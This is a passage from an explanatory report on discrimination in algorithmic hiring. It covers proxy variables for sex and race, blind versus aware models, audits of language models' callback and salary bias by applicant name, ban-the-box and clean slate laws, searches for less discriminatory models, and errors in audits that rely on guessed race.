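If the remaining features reveal the attribute, a vendor can try deleting those too. Parasurama and Sedoc did this with their strong classifier, removing the words that best predicted sex. Deleting 1,000 words lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.78, and deleting 10,000 lowered it to 0.72. It fell to 0.54, close to guessing, only after they deleted 40,000, and by then their résumé-screening model was useless.

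The screening model lost no accuracy until the classifier's AUC for predicting sex fell to about 0.7, so a vendor can remove a fair amount of information about sex without making screening less accurate. But these figures are uncertain in both directions, because Parasurama and Sedoc didn't retrain either model on the shortened résumés. A retrained classifier might have predicted sex better from the remaining words, and a retrained screening model might have lost less accuracy. They also measured the screening model by how well it predicted past callbacks. If recruiters had favored men, some of the lost accuracy came from the model no longer reproducing that bias.

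De-Arteaga and colleagues found so many words correlated with sex in the biographies they studied that deleting all of them wouldn't be feasible. When Parasurama and Sedoc used a standard method to remove gender associations from a model's representation of words, the AUC for predicting gender fell only from 0.68 to 0.67.

### A test for proxy capacity

*Proxy capacity* is the extent to which someone could recreate a protected attribute from a feature. The term comes from *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024). *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) turned it into a numerical test and tried its methods on artificial and census data, not hiring data. Sharma works for Upstart, a lending company that has applied for patents on some of the methods.

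The test looks for the most revealing value of a feature. Let π be a group's share of all applicants, and let B be how many times more common a value must be among the group's members than among other people before it counts as a proxy. The test flags the feature if, among the people with some value, the group's share is at least

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

If a value is three times as common among women as among men, and half the applicants are women, an applicant with that value has a 75 percent chance of being a woman. For a group that makes up 11.7 percent of applicants, a value three times as common among members as among other applicants gives a 28 percent chance of membership. A fixed threshold for this probability would be unfair to small groups. To reach 95 percent, a value would have to be 19 times as common among members as among other applicants if the group makes up half the applicants,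 but about 614 times as common if it makes up 3 percent.

Checking a feature's most revealing value catches proxies that averages miss. In census data, being from the United States scored higher on one common measure of average association with Asian or Pacific Islander race than being from China, India or Vietnam. Few people in the data came from those three countries, so each country contributed little to the average, even though coming from one of them was strong evidence of a person's race.

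Sharma also proposes adjusting a proxy instead of deleting it. In data on Californians' incomes, about 29 percent of people without a high-school diploma were categorized as "some other race", compared with 11.7 percent of everyone. The test flagged education as a proxy with B set at 3. Deleting education lowered the AUC for predicting who earned over $50,000 from 0.896 to 0.887. Sharma instead trained a second model to shift each person's recorded education up or down, making the levels of education less concentrated in one group. This model needed race data for training but not for scoring. At one setting, people categorized as "some other race" made up at most 16 percent of any education level, and the income model kept about three-quarters of the accuracy that education had added.

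The method checks one feature at a time, which leaves a serious gap. In the earlier example, each of the five hobbies was 1.5 times as common among women, so each would pass the test with B at 3. The combination of all five is about 7.6 times as common among women and identifies a woman with 88 percent confidence. Sharma acknowledges that features can reveal a group jointly after each has passed. The adjustment relies on this, because it calculates each person's correction from other features that jointly carry information about the group.

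### When a proxy is also a qualification

Whether education counts as a proxy in Sharma's example depends on the value of B the firm chooses. With B at 19, the threshold would be about 72 percent and education would pass easily. Sharma leaves the choice to the organization and its experts, and suggests using features they already accept as reference points. Credit scores, for example, differ between racial groups, but lenders and regulators generally accept them.

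Statistics can't show whether a feature should be removed, because the same feature can be both a good clue to sex and a good reason to hire someone. "Forklift" was among the words that best identified men in Parasurama and Sedoc's résumés. A vendor could delete it for a software job without losing anything, but deleting it for a warehouse job that requires forklift driving would hide that skill in all applicants who have it, including women.

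It can be hard to tell whether a feature is irrelevant to a job. Tan and colleagues treated all their added details as irrelevant, but they accept that membership of a robotics club might suggest technical interest. They considered languages a clearer test, since none of their job descriptions required one. Yet about three-quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, and an employer there might value Mandarin without mentioning it in the advertisement.

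Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, compares whole models instead of sorting features into proxies and qualifications. If two models predict equally well and only one uses postcodes, the one without postcodes is fairer. But when the model with weaker proxies is also slightly less accurate, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up. Fagan suggests that lawmakers could set limits on proxies over time, as courts learn more about them.

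### Inferring an attribute and using it

A model that can infer an applicant's sex doesn't necessarily use it. Weerts and colleagues propose testing separately for proxy capacity and proxy use, and Leininger and colleagues describe leakage as a precondition for bias, not evidence of it. In the linear ranker described earlier, the ability to reconstruct sex does no harm unless the ratings contain a penalty for being a woman.

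Tan and colleagues did find effects on selection. They asked models to choose between each résumé with added details and the same résumé without them, counting a tie as half a win. For jobs that neither sex dominates, the versions suggesting a Chinese applicant won 64.8 percent of the time, and those suggesting an Indian applicant won 58 percent. Every group's versions won more than half the time, so the added details themselves also seem to have helped. In a second test, the résumés differed only in the language line, and the Chinese version did best with all four models tested. The gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.8 to 13.3 percentage points.

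Chen and Xiao found that when their models scored résumés from 0 to 100, minority applicants' scores differed from Anglo applicants' by less than 0.13 points on average, although the models could often tell the groups apart. Most models recommended every applicant for the shortlist, so that test could hardly have detected discrimination. In head-to-head comparisons without ties, minority applicants appeared to be chosen only 0.39 times as often as Anglo applicants, far below the usual 0.8 threshold for disparate impact. That gap disappeared when the models could declare a tie, which most did at least 94 percent of the time. Tan and colleagues allowed ties, so a ban on ties doesn't explain their result, but Chen and Xiao's finding shows how easily a test's design can create a gap.

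Looking inside a model gives more direct evidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared their occupation model before and after deleting names and pronouns. The model then gave more weight to the word "women" for every occupation, which suggests that the word had become a substitute for them. This happened even in occupations where men and women fared about equally, so using a proxy doesn't always produce a gap.

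*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) went further by changing the model. The researchers added a line to anonymous résumés linking the applicant to the alumni of a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown or Emory. Models treated the two groups differently. Colleges also differ in prestige and location, so this alone wouldn't prove the models were using race. But the gap shrank significantly when the researchers blocked the part of the models' internal activity that represented race, which they had identified using separate data. The models were therefore probably using race inferred from the college.

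Such tests are hard to run on a vendor's private model, and an explanation of a single decision can be misleading. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) describes a man whom a lending model rates as a good risk. The explanation includes his age, savings, last loan, marital status and wish to buy a car, but not his sex. However, the data included no single women who had borrowed for a car, so the explanation could apply only to men. Sonna and Grastien also prove that when a proxy reveals an attribute with certainty, two models can make the same decision about every real person even if only one of them uses the attribute. Résumés seldom reveal an attribute with certainty, but the closer they come to doing so, the less it matters to an applicant which of the two models a firm uses.

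## Does a blind model select differently from an aware one?

A blind model should differ less from an aware one the more the rest of a file reveals about someone's race or sex. A firm can measure the difference by training its model with and without race and sex and comparing whom each version picks. Researchers have done this with data from courts and colleges, and have run related tests with data on unemployed workers and mortgages. Most of these studies are several years old and use simpler models than many employers use now.

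### Releasing defendants in New York

Yang and Dobbie made the most detailed comparison, using 264,379 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 in which judges had released Black and white men before trial. Each model predicted whether a man would miss a court date, from facts such as his age, current charges, past convictions and earlier missed court dates. Yang and Dobbie then simulated releasing only the men with the lowest predicted risk.

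Black men made up 76 percent of the defendants. The table gives their share of the men each model would release.

| Defendants released | Race included | Race dropped | Race set to its average | Trained on white men only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63.6% | 69.5% | 70.4% | 70.3% |
| 70% | 69.0% | 71.8% | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| 90% | 73.8% | 74.3% | 74.3% | 74.5% |

Dropping race made a large difference when the model released half the men, and it barely reduced accuracy. Among the men released, 8.35 percent missed court under the aware model and 8.38 percent under the blind one. The third model, which uses Pope and Sydnor's correction, raised the Black share of men released by less than a percentage point. Yang and Dobbie emphasize the effect of race that remains in a blind model, but in their data, dropping race removed most of that effect.

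The models differed most when they released few people. Employers often call back only about one applicant in ten, so the choice of model could matter more in hiring.

The published weights and averages give a rough breakdown of the gap in predicted risk. With other inputs equal, the aware model rated Black men 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss court. Differences between the groups' averages on the other inputs, each multiplied by its weight, add about 2.1 points.

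| Part of the gap, in percentage points | Race included | Race dropped | Race set to its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured facts other than race | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Race, directly or through proxies | 3.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Total | 5.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

About a tenth of the race penalty remained, because a man's charges and record are weak clues to his race. Résumés are better clues to sex. Parasurama and Sedoc's classifier had an AUC of 0.82, which would correspond to an R² of about 0.3 if the groups were equal in size and the scores were normally distributed. A blind résumé ranker might therefore keep about three-tenths of a penalty against women.

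### Colleges, unemployment offices and lenders

Including race in the model lowered the Black share of released men in New York, but it could raise the Black share of admitted students in Kleinberg and colleagues' college data. The New York simulation applied one cutoff to everyone, so the race penalty counted against every Black defendant, while a college can offset such a penalty by setting a separate cutoff for Black applicants.

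The effect of dropping race also depends on whether a high score helps or hurts the person scored. In the unemployment program that Pope and Sydnor used to test their correction, a high score can bring extra help with finding a job. If Black workers take longer to find jobs than their other characteristics suggest, a blind model will underestimate their need, and they would get less help.

Two models that both leave out race can also treat racial groups differently. *Predictably Unequal* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning models for predicting mortgage defaults. The machine-learning models can be more accurate but widen racial disparities, because some groups gain more than others from better prediction. According to the paper, a flexible model may do this by finding real patterns that a simple one misses, or by combining other variables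 into a proxy for the excluded characteristic. If a firm's racial gap grows after it buys a more powerful model, the model has not necessarily reconstructed race.

### Why a gap remains after the attribute is gone

Of the three main causes, dropping the attribute can reduce only label bias, and only to the extent that other inputs don't act as proxies for the attribute. Ceccon and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, from which a model can tell a patient's sex almost perfectly. They relabeled a fifth of the women with a disease as healthy in the training data. Although sex was not an input, the gap between the shares of sick men and sick women whom the model identified rose from 1 to 9 percentage points. It rose to 48 points when they relabeled all the sick women.

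Ceccon and colleagues removed 80 percent of the disadvantaged group's training examples in eight comparisons, and the gap never changed by more than 3 points. Developers often blame such gaps on having too few examples from a group, but a firm with biased ratings would gain little by collecting more ratings.

The second cause is real differences in measured facts, which remain when the attribute is dropped. In New York, Black defendants had previously missed an average of 1.9 court dates, compared with 0.9 for white defendants. Past absences were among the strongest predictors of future ones, so this difference affected every model's scores. Yang and Dobbie consider such remaining gaps legitimate. They sympathize with critics who say that biased policing inflates Black defendants' records, but they know of no government that adjusts conviction records for this.

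The third cause is that a feature can predict differently in different groups. Yang and Dobbie found signs of this when they trained a model on white men alone. Being ten years older lowered predicted risk by 1.2 points in that model but by 2.6 points in the model trained on both groups with race included. A property charge raised predicted risk by 2.6 points in the first model and lowered it by 1.3 points in the second. Dropping race makes this problem harder to fix, because a blind model can't learn a separate weight for each group.

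In this case the different weights hardly changed who was released. The white-only model released almost the same share of Black men as the corrected one. But career breaks, which often mean something different for women than for men, could matter more in a hiring model.

A firm needs data on applicants' sex to tell these causes apart. It can train a model with sex included to estimate the penalty, then train separate models on men and women to see whether the weights differ. Even then, the ratings alone won't show how much of the penalty comes from prejudice.

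### Language models and names

A general-purpose language model isn't trained on one employer's past hires, and there is no sex column to delete. To test whether it responds to identity, researchers usually change the applicant's name and keep everything else the same, as in a correspondence study.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly*, tested 14 language models on about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level American jobs. They made four pairs of candidates for each advertisement, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The two candidates in a pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model answered yes or no to a phone interview for every candidate.

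The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favored white names by 2.1 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points a large field experiment found among human recruiters at 108 big companies. Nine of the 13 later models favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no significant gap. The table shows the models for which Gao and colleagues give release dates with the results.

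| Model | Released | White callback rate minus Black rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.9 points, while 10 of the 12 later models with results favored women by up to 5.8 points.

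Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training, which teaches a model how to behave, pushed newer models away from the bias in the text they first learned from. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. The claim of a reversal over time also depends on a single model from 2023, and the two models from July 2024 differ from each other more than GPT-4o-mini differs from the 2026 model. An employer would do better to test the model it uses than to rely on the model's age.

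Many decisions can change even when the average gap is small. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers to the two candidates in 5.8 percent of pairs, choosing only the white candidate 953 times and only the Black candidate 443 times. Llama-3.1-8B's answers differed in about 15 percent of pairs, although its average gap was 3 points. Gao and colleagues didn't compare two white names or two Black names, so some of these differences may come from the particular names and not from race.

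### Salaries and the words around the name

Language models seem to estimate higher salaries for men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 realistic résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. All versions of a résumé had the same work history, education and skills. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert.

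The male versions received higher average salary estimates in all ten combinations of model and role. The gap ranged from 1.0 to 2.8 percent, or $756 to $2,715 a year. Differences by race were less consistent. In the ordinary recruiter role, GPT-3.5 gave significantly different salaries in 19 of 30 comparisons between groups, while Llama did so in none.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues, whose newer models mostly favored women, because the two studies used different models, tasks and résumés. Keita and colleagues varied the descriptions as well as the name and pronouns. They might describe a man as "technical" and a "technical lead", and a woman as "understanding" and a "people manager". An employer could reasonably pay a technical lead more, so part of the gap may not be bias.

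To separate the effect of an applicant's name, title and pronouns from that of the description, the researchers took 300 of the résumés and gave some of the men the female-coded descriptions and some of the women the male-coded ones. With the same description, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the ordinary recruiter's estimate by 1.2 to 1.5 percent in three of four models and had no detectable effect in the fourth, GPT-4o-mini. For the senior HR expert, they had a detectable effect only in Llama. Male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in every case, by 1.0 to 2.9 percent.

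Deleting names and pronouns would therefore probably remove only part of the salary gap in these résumés. Where the name and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for a third to three-fifths of the gap. Real descriptions probably differ less sharply than these, which came from a language model's lists of stereotypical words.

### Hiding the name or telling the model to ignore it

Removing the names from Gao and colleagues' pairs would make the two candidates identical, so the gap would disappear automatically. Real applicants differ in other ways, and experiments with nameless résumés in Singapore and Sydney had conflicting results on whether those differences lead models to favor some groups. An employer that hides names still has to test whether its model favors some groups based on the remaining information.

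Telling a model to be fair is easier than editing résumés, but less reliable. Keita and colleagues gave models the role of either an ordinary recruiter or a senior HR expert with formal ethics or fairness training. The gap between men and women was smaller with the expert role in three models and larger in two. The roles also differed in experience and method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the fairness training.

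According to Keita and colleagues, telling a model not to discriminate reduced bias against disabled applicants in one study but only concealed racial bias in another. They also cite *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. The models then favored Black and female candidates, with interview rates differing by up to 12 points.

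Instructions can change how much a model relies on a name. When Keita and colleagues told models to estimate a salary "based on the name only", the gap between estimates for men and women grew in eight of ten cases, although the models received the whole résumé. This doesn't show that telling a model to ignore the name would shrink the gap. A model may follow that instruction less easily, because it has already processed the name by the time it answers.

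### Would software react to a missing criminal record?

None of these audits included criminal records, so they can't show whether software reproduces the effect that Agan and Starr found when stores removed the box. In theory, a simple ranker could reproduce it without knowing anyone's race.

In the earlier warehouse example, a worker is worth 10 without a record and 2 with one, and the cutoff is 8. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply. Thirty of the Black applicants and 10 of the white applicants have records. Eighty of the Black applicants and 20 of the white applicants live on the north side of town, and the rest live on the south side. Within each race, records are equally common on both sides.

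If the ranker receives applicants' records, it picks everyone without one. If the warehouse deletes the records, the ranker learns from past employees that workers from the north side do worse. Because 26 percent of northern applicants have records, their expected value is 7.9, and the ranker rejects all of them. On the south side, 14 percent have records, so the expected value is 8.9 and the ranker picks everyone.

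| Applicants called back | Ranker receives records | Records deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Black, without a record | 70 of 70 | 14 of 70 |
| Black, with a record | 0 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| White, without a record | 90 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
| White, with a record | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The 18 white applicants without records who lose their callbacks live on the north side. As in the original example, the ranker would call everyone if it had no information about race, and every white applicant and no Black applicants if it were given their race. Here, hiding race reduces the harm from hiding records, but preventing it also requires removing the address.

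A language model is easier to test. For each job advertisement, a researcher could write six versions of one application, three with a Black name and three with a white one. For each name, the form would report no conviction, report one, or omit the question. The researcher would then check whether the racial gap in callbacks is wider when the form omits the question than when it reports no conviction. Showing harm would also require a lower callback rate for Black applicants when the question is omitted than when the form reports no conviction.

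The researcher should also ask the model how likely each applicant is to have a conviction when the form doesn't say. Agan and Starr had to infer employers' beliefs from callbacks, but a researcher can compare a model's stated guesses with survey data on real conviction rates. Adding a GED to some applications would show whether the model uses that stronger clue to a conviction, which employers in Agan and Starr's experiment seemed to ignore. The model's stated guesses may not match the basis for its decisions, so its callbacks would still be the main evidence.

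Such a test would be cheap and precise. With as many pairs as Gao and colleagues used, and a model that changed its answers as often as GPT-3.5-turbo, the standard error for a change in the racial gap would be about 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 1.8 for Agan and Starr's estimate of 3.7 points. The result is hard to predict because the newer models prefer Black names and so might not penalize Black applicants for a missing record.

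Testing a ranker trained on an employer's own data is harder, because the researcher needs criminal records, race and job performance for the same people. The Texas hospital that Weiss and colleagues studied had criminal records but no data on race. An employer that runs background checks and tracks its workers' race and performance ratings could train one ranker with criminal records and one without, leave race out of both, and compare their selections.

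## What can be done instead, and what the law allows

Hiding a criminal record doesn't make an employer more willing to hire someone who has one, and deleting the sex column doesn't remove prejudice from the ratings a model learns from. Other measures try to change the employer's reasons for rejecting applicants, change how the model is trained, or check who gets selected and respond to the results. Some look promising, but US law forbids a few of the most direct corrections.

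### Making it safer to hire someone with a record

Cullen, Dobbie and Hoffman (2022), in *Increasing the Demand for Workers with a Criminal Record*, tested what would persuade employers to accept workers they know have criminal records. They worked with an American staffing platform where businesses post short-term jobs that any qualified worker can take. The platform's background check had been screening out up to 30 percent of potential workers.

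In March and April 2020, the platform asked 1,095 hiring managers at 913 businesses whether they would accept workers with criminal records for their jobs, and randomly varied the terms. The managers knew their answers could affect which workers they got later, so the answers are more reliable than those in an ordinary survey.

| Terms | Businesses that said yes |
|---|---|
| No special terms | 39% |
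| Platform pays the worker's whole wage | 54% |
| Insurance for up to $5,000 of theft or safety damage | 51% |
| Worker has already done one job well on the platform | 50% |
| No arrest or conviction in the past year | 60% |

Even free labor raised the share of businesses willing to take workers with a record by only 15 percentage points. The insurance was as effective as an 80 percent wage subsidy. Cullen and colleagues estimate that insurance and the two kinds of screening could increase demand for these workers at a tenth to a half of the cost of subsidies. The one-year rule persuaded the most businesses, but it doesn't help people with a record less than a year old.

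Raising the insurance limit to $100,000 or $5 million added only about four points, which could be due to chance. Managers therefore seem to worry more about petty theft than about rare disasters. They also seem to overestimate the risk. The typical job paid $15 an hour, so 80 percent of a day's wage is $96. Insurance for $5,000 is worth that much only if the chance of such a loss is 96/5,000, or 1.9 percent a day, about one loss every ten weeks. Managers may also have been willing to pay extra to avoid uncertainty.

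The platform ran the background check only after matching a worker to a job, and about 5 percent of people with criminal records finished a first job before the result arrived. They earned five stars on 87 percent of jobs, compared with 86 percent for other workers, and had fewer no-shows and bad ratings. Managers had expected worse, and telling them the five-star figure raised the share willing to accept workers with records by about 6 percentage points.

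Insurance could also protect people without records from the side effects of ban the box. In the warehouse example, the group where 30 percent had records fell just short of the cutoff of 8. If insurance raised the value of a worker with a record from 2 to 5, the group's average value would be 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5, and the warehouse would call everyone even with records hidden. Cullen and colleagues didn't test insurance with records hidden, so this is only a prediction.

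The experiment measured managers' willingness to accept workers only for short jobs. Only about 14 percent of the managers the platform emailed took part, and their businesses used the platform more than most. But the platform acted on the results by offering insurance for up to $1 million, and by August 2021 more than 12,000 jobs had opened to people with criminal records.

The federal government has offered similar help for years, with little effect. Its bonding program provides $5,000 of insurance, but issued only 1,691 policies in the year Cullen and colleagues looked at, perhaps because few employers know about it. A federal tax credit was worth 25 to 40 percent of a worker's first-year wages, depending on hours worked. *Second Chance Hiring*, a 2026 brief from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that funds social policy research, concludes that the credit doesn't increase hiring of people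 with records. Cullen and colleagues' results suggest that a 40 percent subsidy would persuade only about 6 more businesses in 100.

### Limiting what employers do with a record

Ban-the-box laws mostly control when an employer learns about a criminal record, but some states also restrict how the employer can use it. Granik and Kulow note that some states require a legitimate business reason for rejecting someone over a record, and that some laws forbid the use of arrest or juvenile records. New York's Correction Law lets employers reject a person over a conviction only if it is directly related to the job or if hiring the person would create an unreasonable risk.

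Federal law reaches a similar result through disparate impact. In *Green v. Missouri Pacific Railroad* (1975), an appeals court ruled against a railroad that refused to hire anyone convicted of more than a minor traffic offense. The policy excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate, and the court found no business need for such a broad rule. The EEOC's 2012 guidance took its main factors from that case: the seriousness of the offense, the time since then and the nature of the job.

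Many employers already distinguish between offenses. In Cullen and colleagues' experiment, 6 percent of businesses would accept someone with a violent felony conviction, 27 percent someone with a drug felony and 51 percent someone with a drug misdemeanor. A rule that makes employers consider the offense should therefore meet less resistance than one that makes them ignore it.

There is little evidence that these rules get more people hired. At the Texas hospital that Weiss and colleagues studied, new limits on the reasons for withdrawing an offer didn't significantly narrow the gap in who started work. The rules also take more work to enforce than a ban on asking, because someone has to judge each rejection.

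### Clearing old records

*Clean slate* laws remove eligible records from public view after people complete their sentences. Because they usually leave newer or more serious records visible, they should give employers less reason to guess who has a record than ban the box does.

Suppose a clean slate law clears half the records in the warehouse's group where 30 percent of applicants have one. Of every 100 applicants, 85 now appear to have no record. Seventy of them never had one and are worth 10 each to the warehouse, and the other 15 had theirs cleared. Even if the warehouse still values those 15 at 2 each, the average is 730/85, or about 8.6, so it calls all 85. If every record were hidden, the 70 would not get callbacks.

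Clearing criminal records has had disappointing results so far. According to Arnold Ventures, early research on American clean slate laws found no effect on employment, and a study of sealed convictions in New Zealand found none either. People with records had plenty to regain, since Rose found that a first felony conviction cut earnings by about 30 percent. Employment may not have risen because clearing a record doesn't fill the gaps it left in a person's work history. People may also not know that their record is gone, and so never apply to employers that are stricter about records.

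### Giving a model better outcomes to learn from

A firm that trains a ranker on managers' ratings can instead train it on something managers don't score, such as how many orders a worker packs correctly. If the 3-point penalty for women in the earlier ratings example came from prejudice, this change should remove it. It is probably the most valuable change a firm can make to a model, because biased labels combined with strong proxies did the most harm of the data problems that Ceccon and colleagues tested.

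Firms can't always measure performance directly. A manager's work is harder to count than packing, and even a count can be unfair if supervisors give some workers easier shifts. The firm also has outcomes only for people it hired. Because the staffing platform's background checks were slow, it happened to get ratings for people it normally excluded. A firm could do the same on purpose by interviewing or hiring a few applicants at random from below its cutoff, though it would make some weaker hires.

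### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Retraining a model on the same data usually gives a slightly different model, because training involves random choices, such as the order in which the program processes past applicants. Two versions can be equally accurate but select different people. A firm can therefore train many versions and use the one with the smallest gap between groups.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, turn this idea into a procedure.

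1. The firm sets the lowest accuracy it can accept.
2. It trains a model and discards it if its accuracy is below that floor.
3. It runs the model on people who weren't in the training data and compares the groups' selection rates.
4. It keeps the model if its gap is the smallest so far.
5. It trains another model if the expected improvement is worth the cost, and otherwise stops.

Suppose a firm sets its floor at 80 percent accuracy and trains five models.

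| Model | Accuracy | Men selected | Women selected | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 4.0 |
| B | 80.6% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 3.0 |
| C | 78.9% | 10.5% | 9.5% | 1.0 |
| D | 80.9% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 5.0 |
| E | 80.4% | 11.2% | 8.8% | 2.4 |

Model C has the smallest gap but isn't accurate enough, so the firm keeps Model E. If training another model costs $200 and the firm values each one-point reduction in the gap at $2,000, it should keep training models only while it expects the next one to reduce the gap by at least 0.1 points.

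The firm can't know that expected reduction exactly. Hays and colleagues show how to calculate an upper limit that is very likely to hold. The firm could show this limit to a court as evidence that it searched long enough. In their tests on credit and housing data, the benefit of each extra model was tiny after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than 10. They didn't test hiring data.

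Whichever model has the smallest measured gap between men's and women's selection rates has it partly by chance. If the firm tests its models on 1,000 men and 1,000 women and selects about a tenth of them, the standard error of each gap is about 1.3 percentage points. The firm should therefore measure that model's gap again on new applicants.

This search suits a firm that wants to keep its model blind, since it uses applicants' sex only to measure the gap. But it can't fix biased ratings, and the accuracy floor may even rule out models that correct for them. In the earlier ratings example, a firm that accepted average squared errors up to 2 would keep the blind ranker and discard the corrected one, even if the penalty that the correction removes came from prejudice.

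Whether a less discriminatory screen exists can decide a disparate impact case. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes three steps. The plaintiff first shows that a neutral practice affects groups differently. The employer can then reply that the practice serves a real business need. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would have met that need with less disparate impact. Showing this usually requires the firm's model or much of its training data, which a rejected applicant doesn't have. Outside hiring, plaintiffs in a complaint against the insurer State Farm asked whether an equally valid way of processing claims would reduce the discriminatory effect, according to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025).

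The law is unclear about how much a firm must spend or give up to use a less discriminatory alternative. Hays and colleagues note that the federal housing department said in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs" for an alternative, but said in 2023 that some extra cost doesn't rule one out. Sharma, who works for a lender, cites the argument that a firm may reject a model that lowers accuracy if accuracy is its business objective. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) mentions proposals to limit the search by time and resources, because there are so many possible models.

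### Comparing outcomes by group

Any of these measures can fail unnoticed, so a firm should also check whom it selects. The usual test is the EEOC's four-fifths rule, which flags a ratio of selection rates below 0.8. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which studied recommendations by the hiring-software vendor pymetrics, explains that the difference must also be too large to be due to chance. It argues that a vendor audit should assess each position separately.

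Pooling can hide discrimination completely. Suppose a vendor screens for two jobs.

| | Women selected | Men selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 30 of 100 (30%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Call-center job | 320 of 400 (80%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 0.89 |
| Both together | 350 of 500 (70%) | 290 of 500 (58%) | 1.21 |

Women do worse than men in both jobs, but the pooled ratio makes the software appear to favor them because most women applied for the job that was easier to get.

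### When the auditor has to guess race

An auditor who lacks data on applicants' race often estimates it from names and addresses. The standard method in the United States, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), starts with the racial makeup of people with a given surname and adjusts it for where the person lives. Suppose 30 percent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 70 percent are white, and a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's area. The chance that the applicant is Black is then (0.3 × 4) / (0.3 × 4 + 0.7), or about 63 percent.

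Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) show in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that when an auditor treats guesses about race as facts, each guessed group's result is a mixture of the true groups' results. This usually makes the groups look more alike than they are.

Suppose an employer has 8,000 white and 2,000 Black applicants, and an auditor guesses each applicant's race. The auditor mistakes 10 percent of the white applicants for Black and 30 percent of the Black applicants for white, so 86 percent of the guesses are right.

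| | White | Black | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callback rate by true race | 14.0% | 10.0% | 0.71 |
| Callback rate by guessed race | 13.7% | 11.5% | 0.84 |

The employer fails the four-fifths test, but the audit shows it passing.

Guessing race can also make a gap appear where none exists. Suppose the employer calls back 14 percent of both groups, but the 800 white applicants whom the auditor takes for Black live in poor areas and have a callback rate of 5 percent. The rate for the other white applicants must then be 15 percent. By guessed race, the rates are 14.9 percent for white applicants and 10.7 percent for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.72. Xin and colleagues found errors of this kind when they compared guessed race with the race people reported on North Carolina voter records. The errors varied with the wealth and racial makeup of the area and could make differences in car insurance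 premiums look larger or smaller than they were.

Even a perfect result across guessed groups proves little about the true groups. Generali Lince and colleagues prove this with a hypothetical firm that scores 1,000 applicants from Group A and 1,000 from Group B on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 800 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 | 600 |
| Above 0.75 | 200 | 400 |

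The firm guesses that everyone below 0.5 belongs to A and everyone else to B, which is right for 90 percent of applicants. It then adjusts the scores so that both guessed groups have the same range, and calls back the top half of each. Of the 800 people it guesses are in A, it calls back 400, all of whom are in A. Of the 1,200 it guesses are in B, it calls back 600, made up of the 200 As and 400 Bs with scores above 0.75. In an audit by guessed group, both groups have a callback rate of exactly 50 percent, but the firm has called back 600 people from A and 400 from B, a ratio of 0.67.

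Keeping the estimated probabilities of each person's race, instead of turning them into yes-or-no guesses, can help measure differences between racial groups. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) tested this on census income data in which people's race was known. For the comparison between racial groups that the data could measure best, the estimate was 0.034 (standard error 0.017), and the true figure was 0.028. But the paper warns that similar accuracy isn't guaranteed with other data. American lenders often have to guess applicants' race because the law mostly bars them from collecting it outside mortgages. Employers have less justification for guessing, because they can ask applicants on a voluntary form and keep the answers away from recruiters.

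### What federal law forbids

Title VII forbids employers from treating a person according to their group's average, even if the average is accurate. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the employer made women pay about 15 percent more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted this average but ruled the policy illegal because many women do not live as long as the average man.

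The same reasoning covers a manager who uses race to guess at criminal records, and it makes an uncorrected ranking model that uses sensitive features very risky. The rule can also hurt the people it protects. In the career-break example, a model that used sex would call back 40 more women than a blind one, but it would reject ten men for breaks it accepted in women. A man could sue over that, so a cautious employer would use the blind model and call back 40 fewer women.

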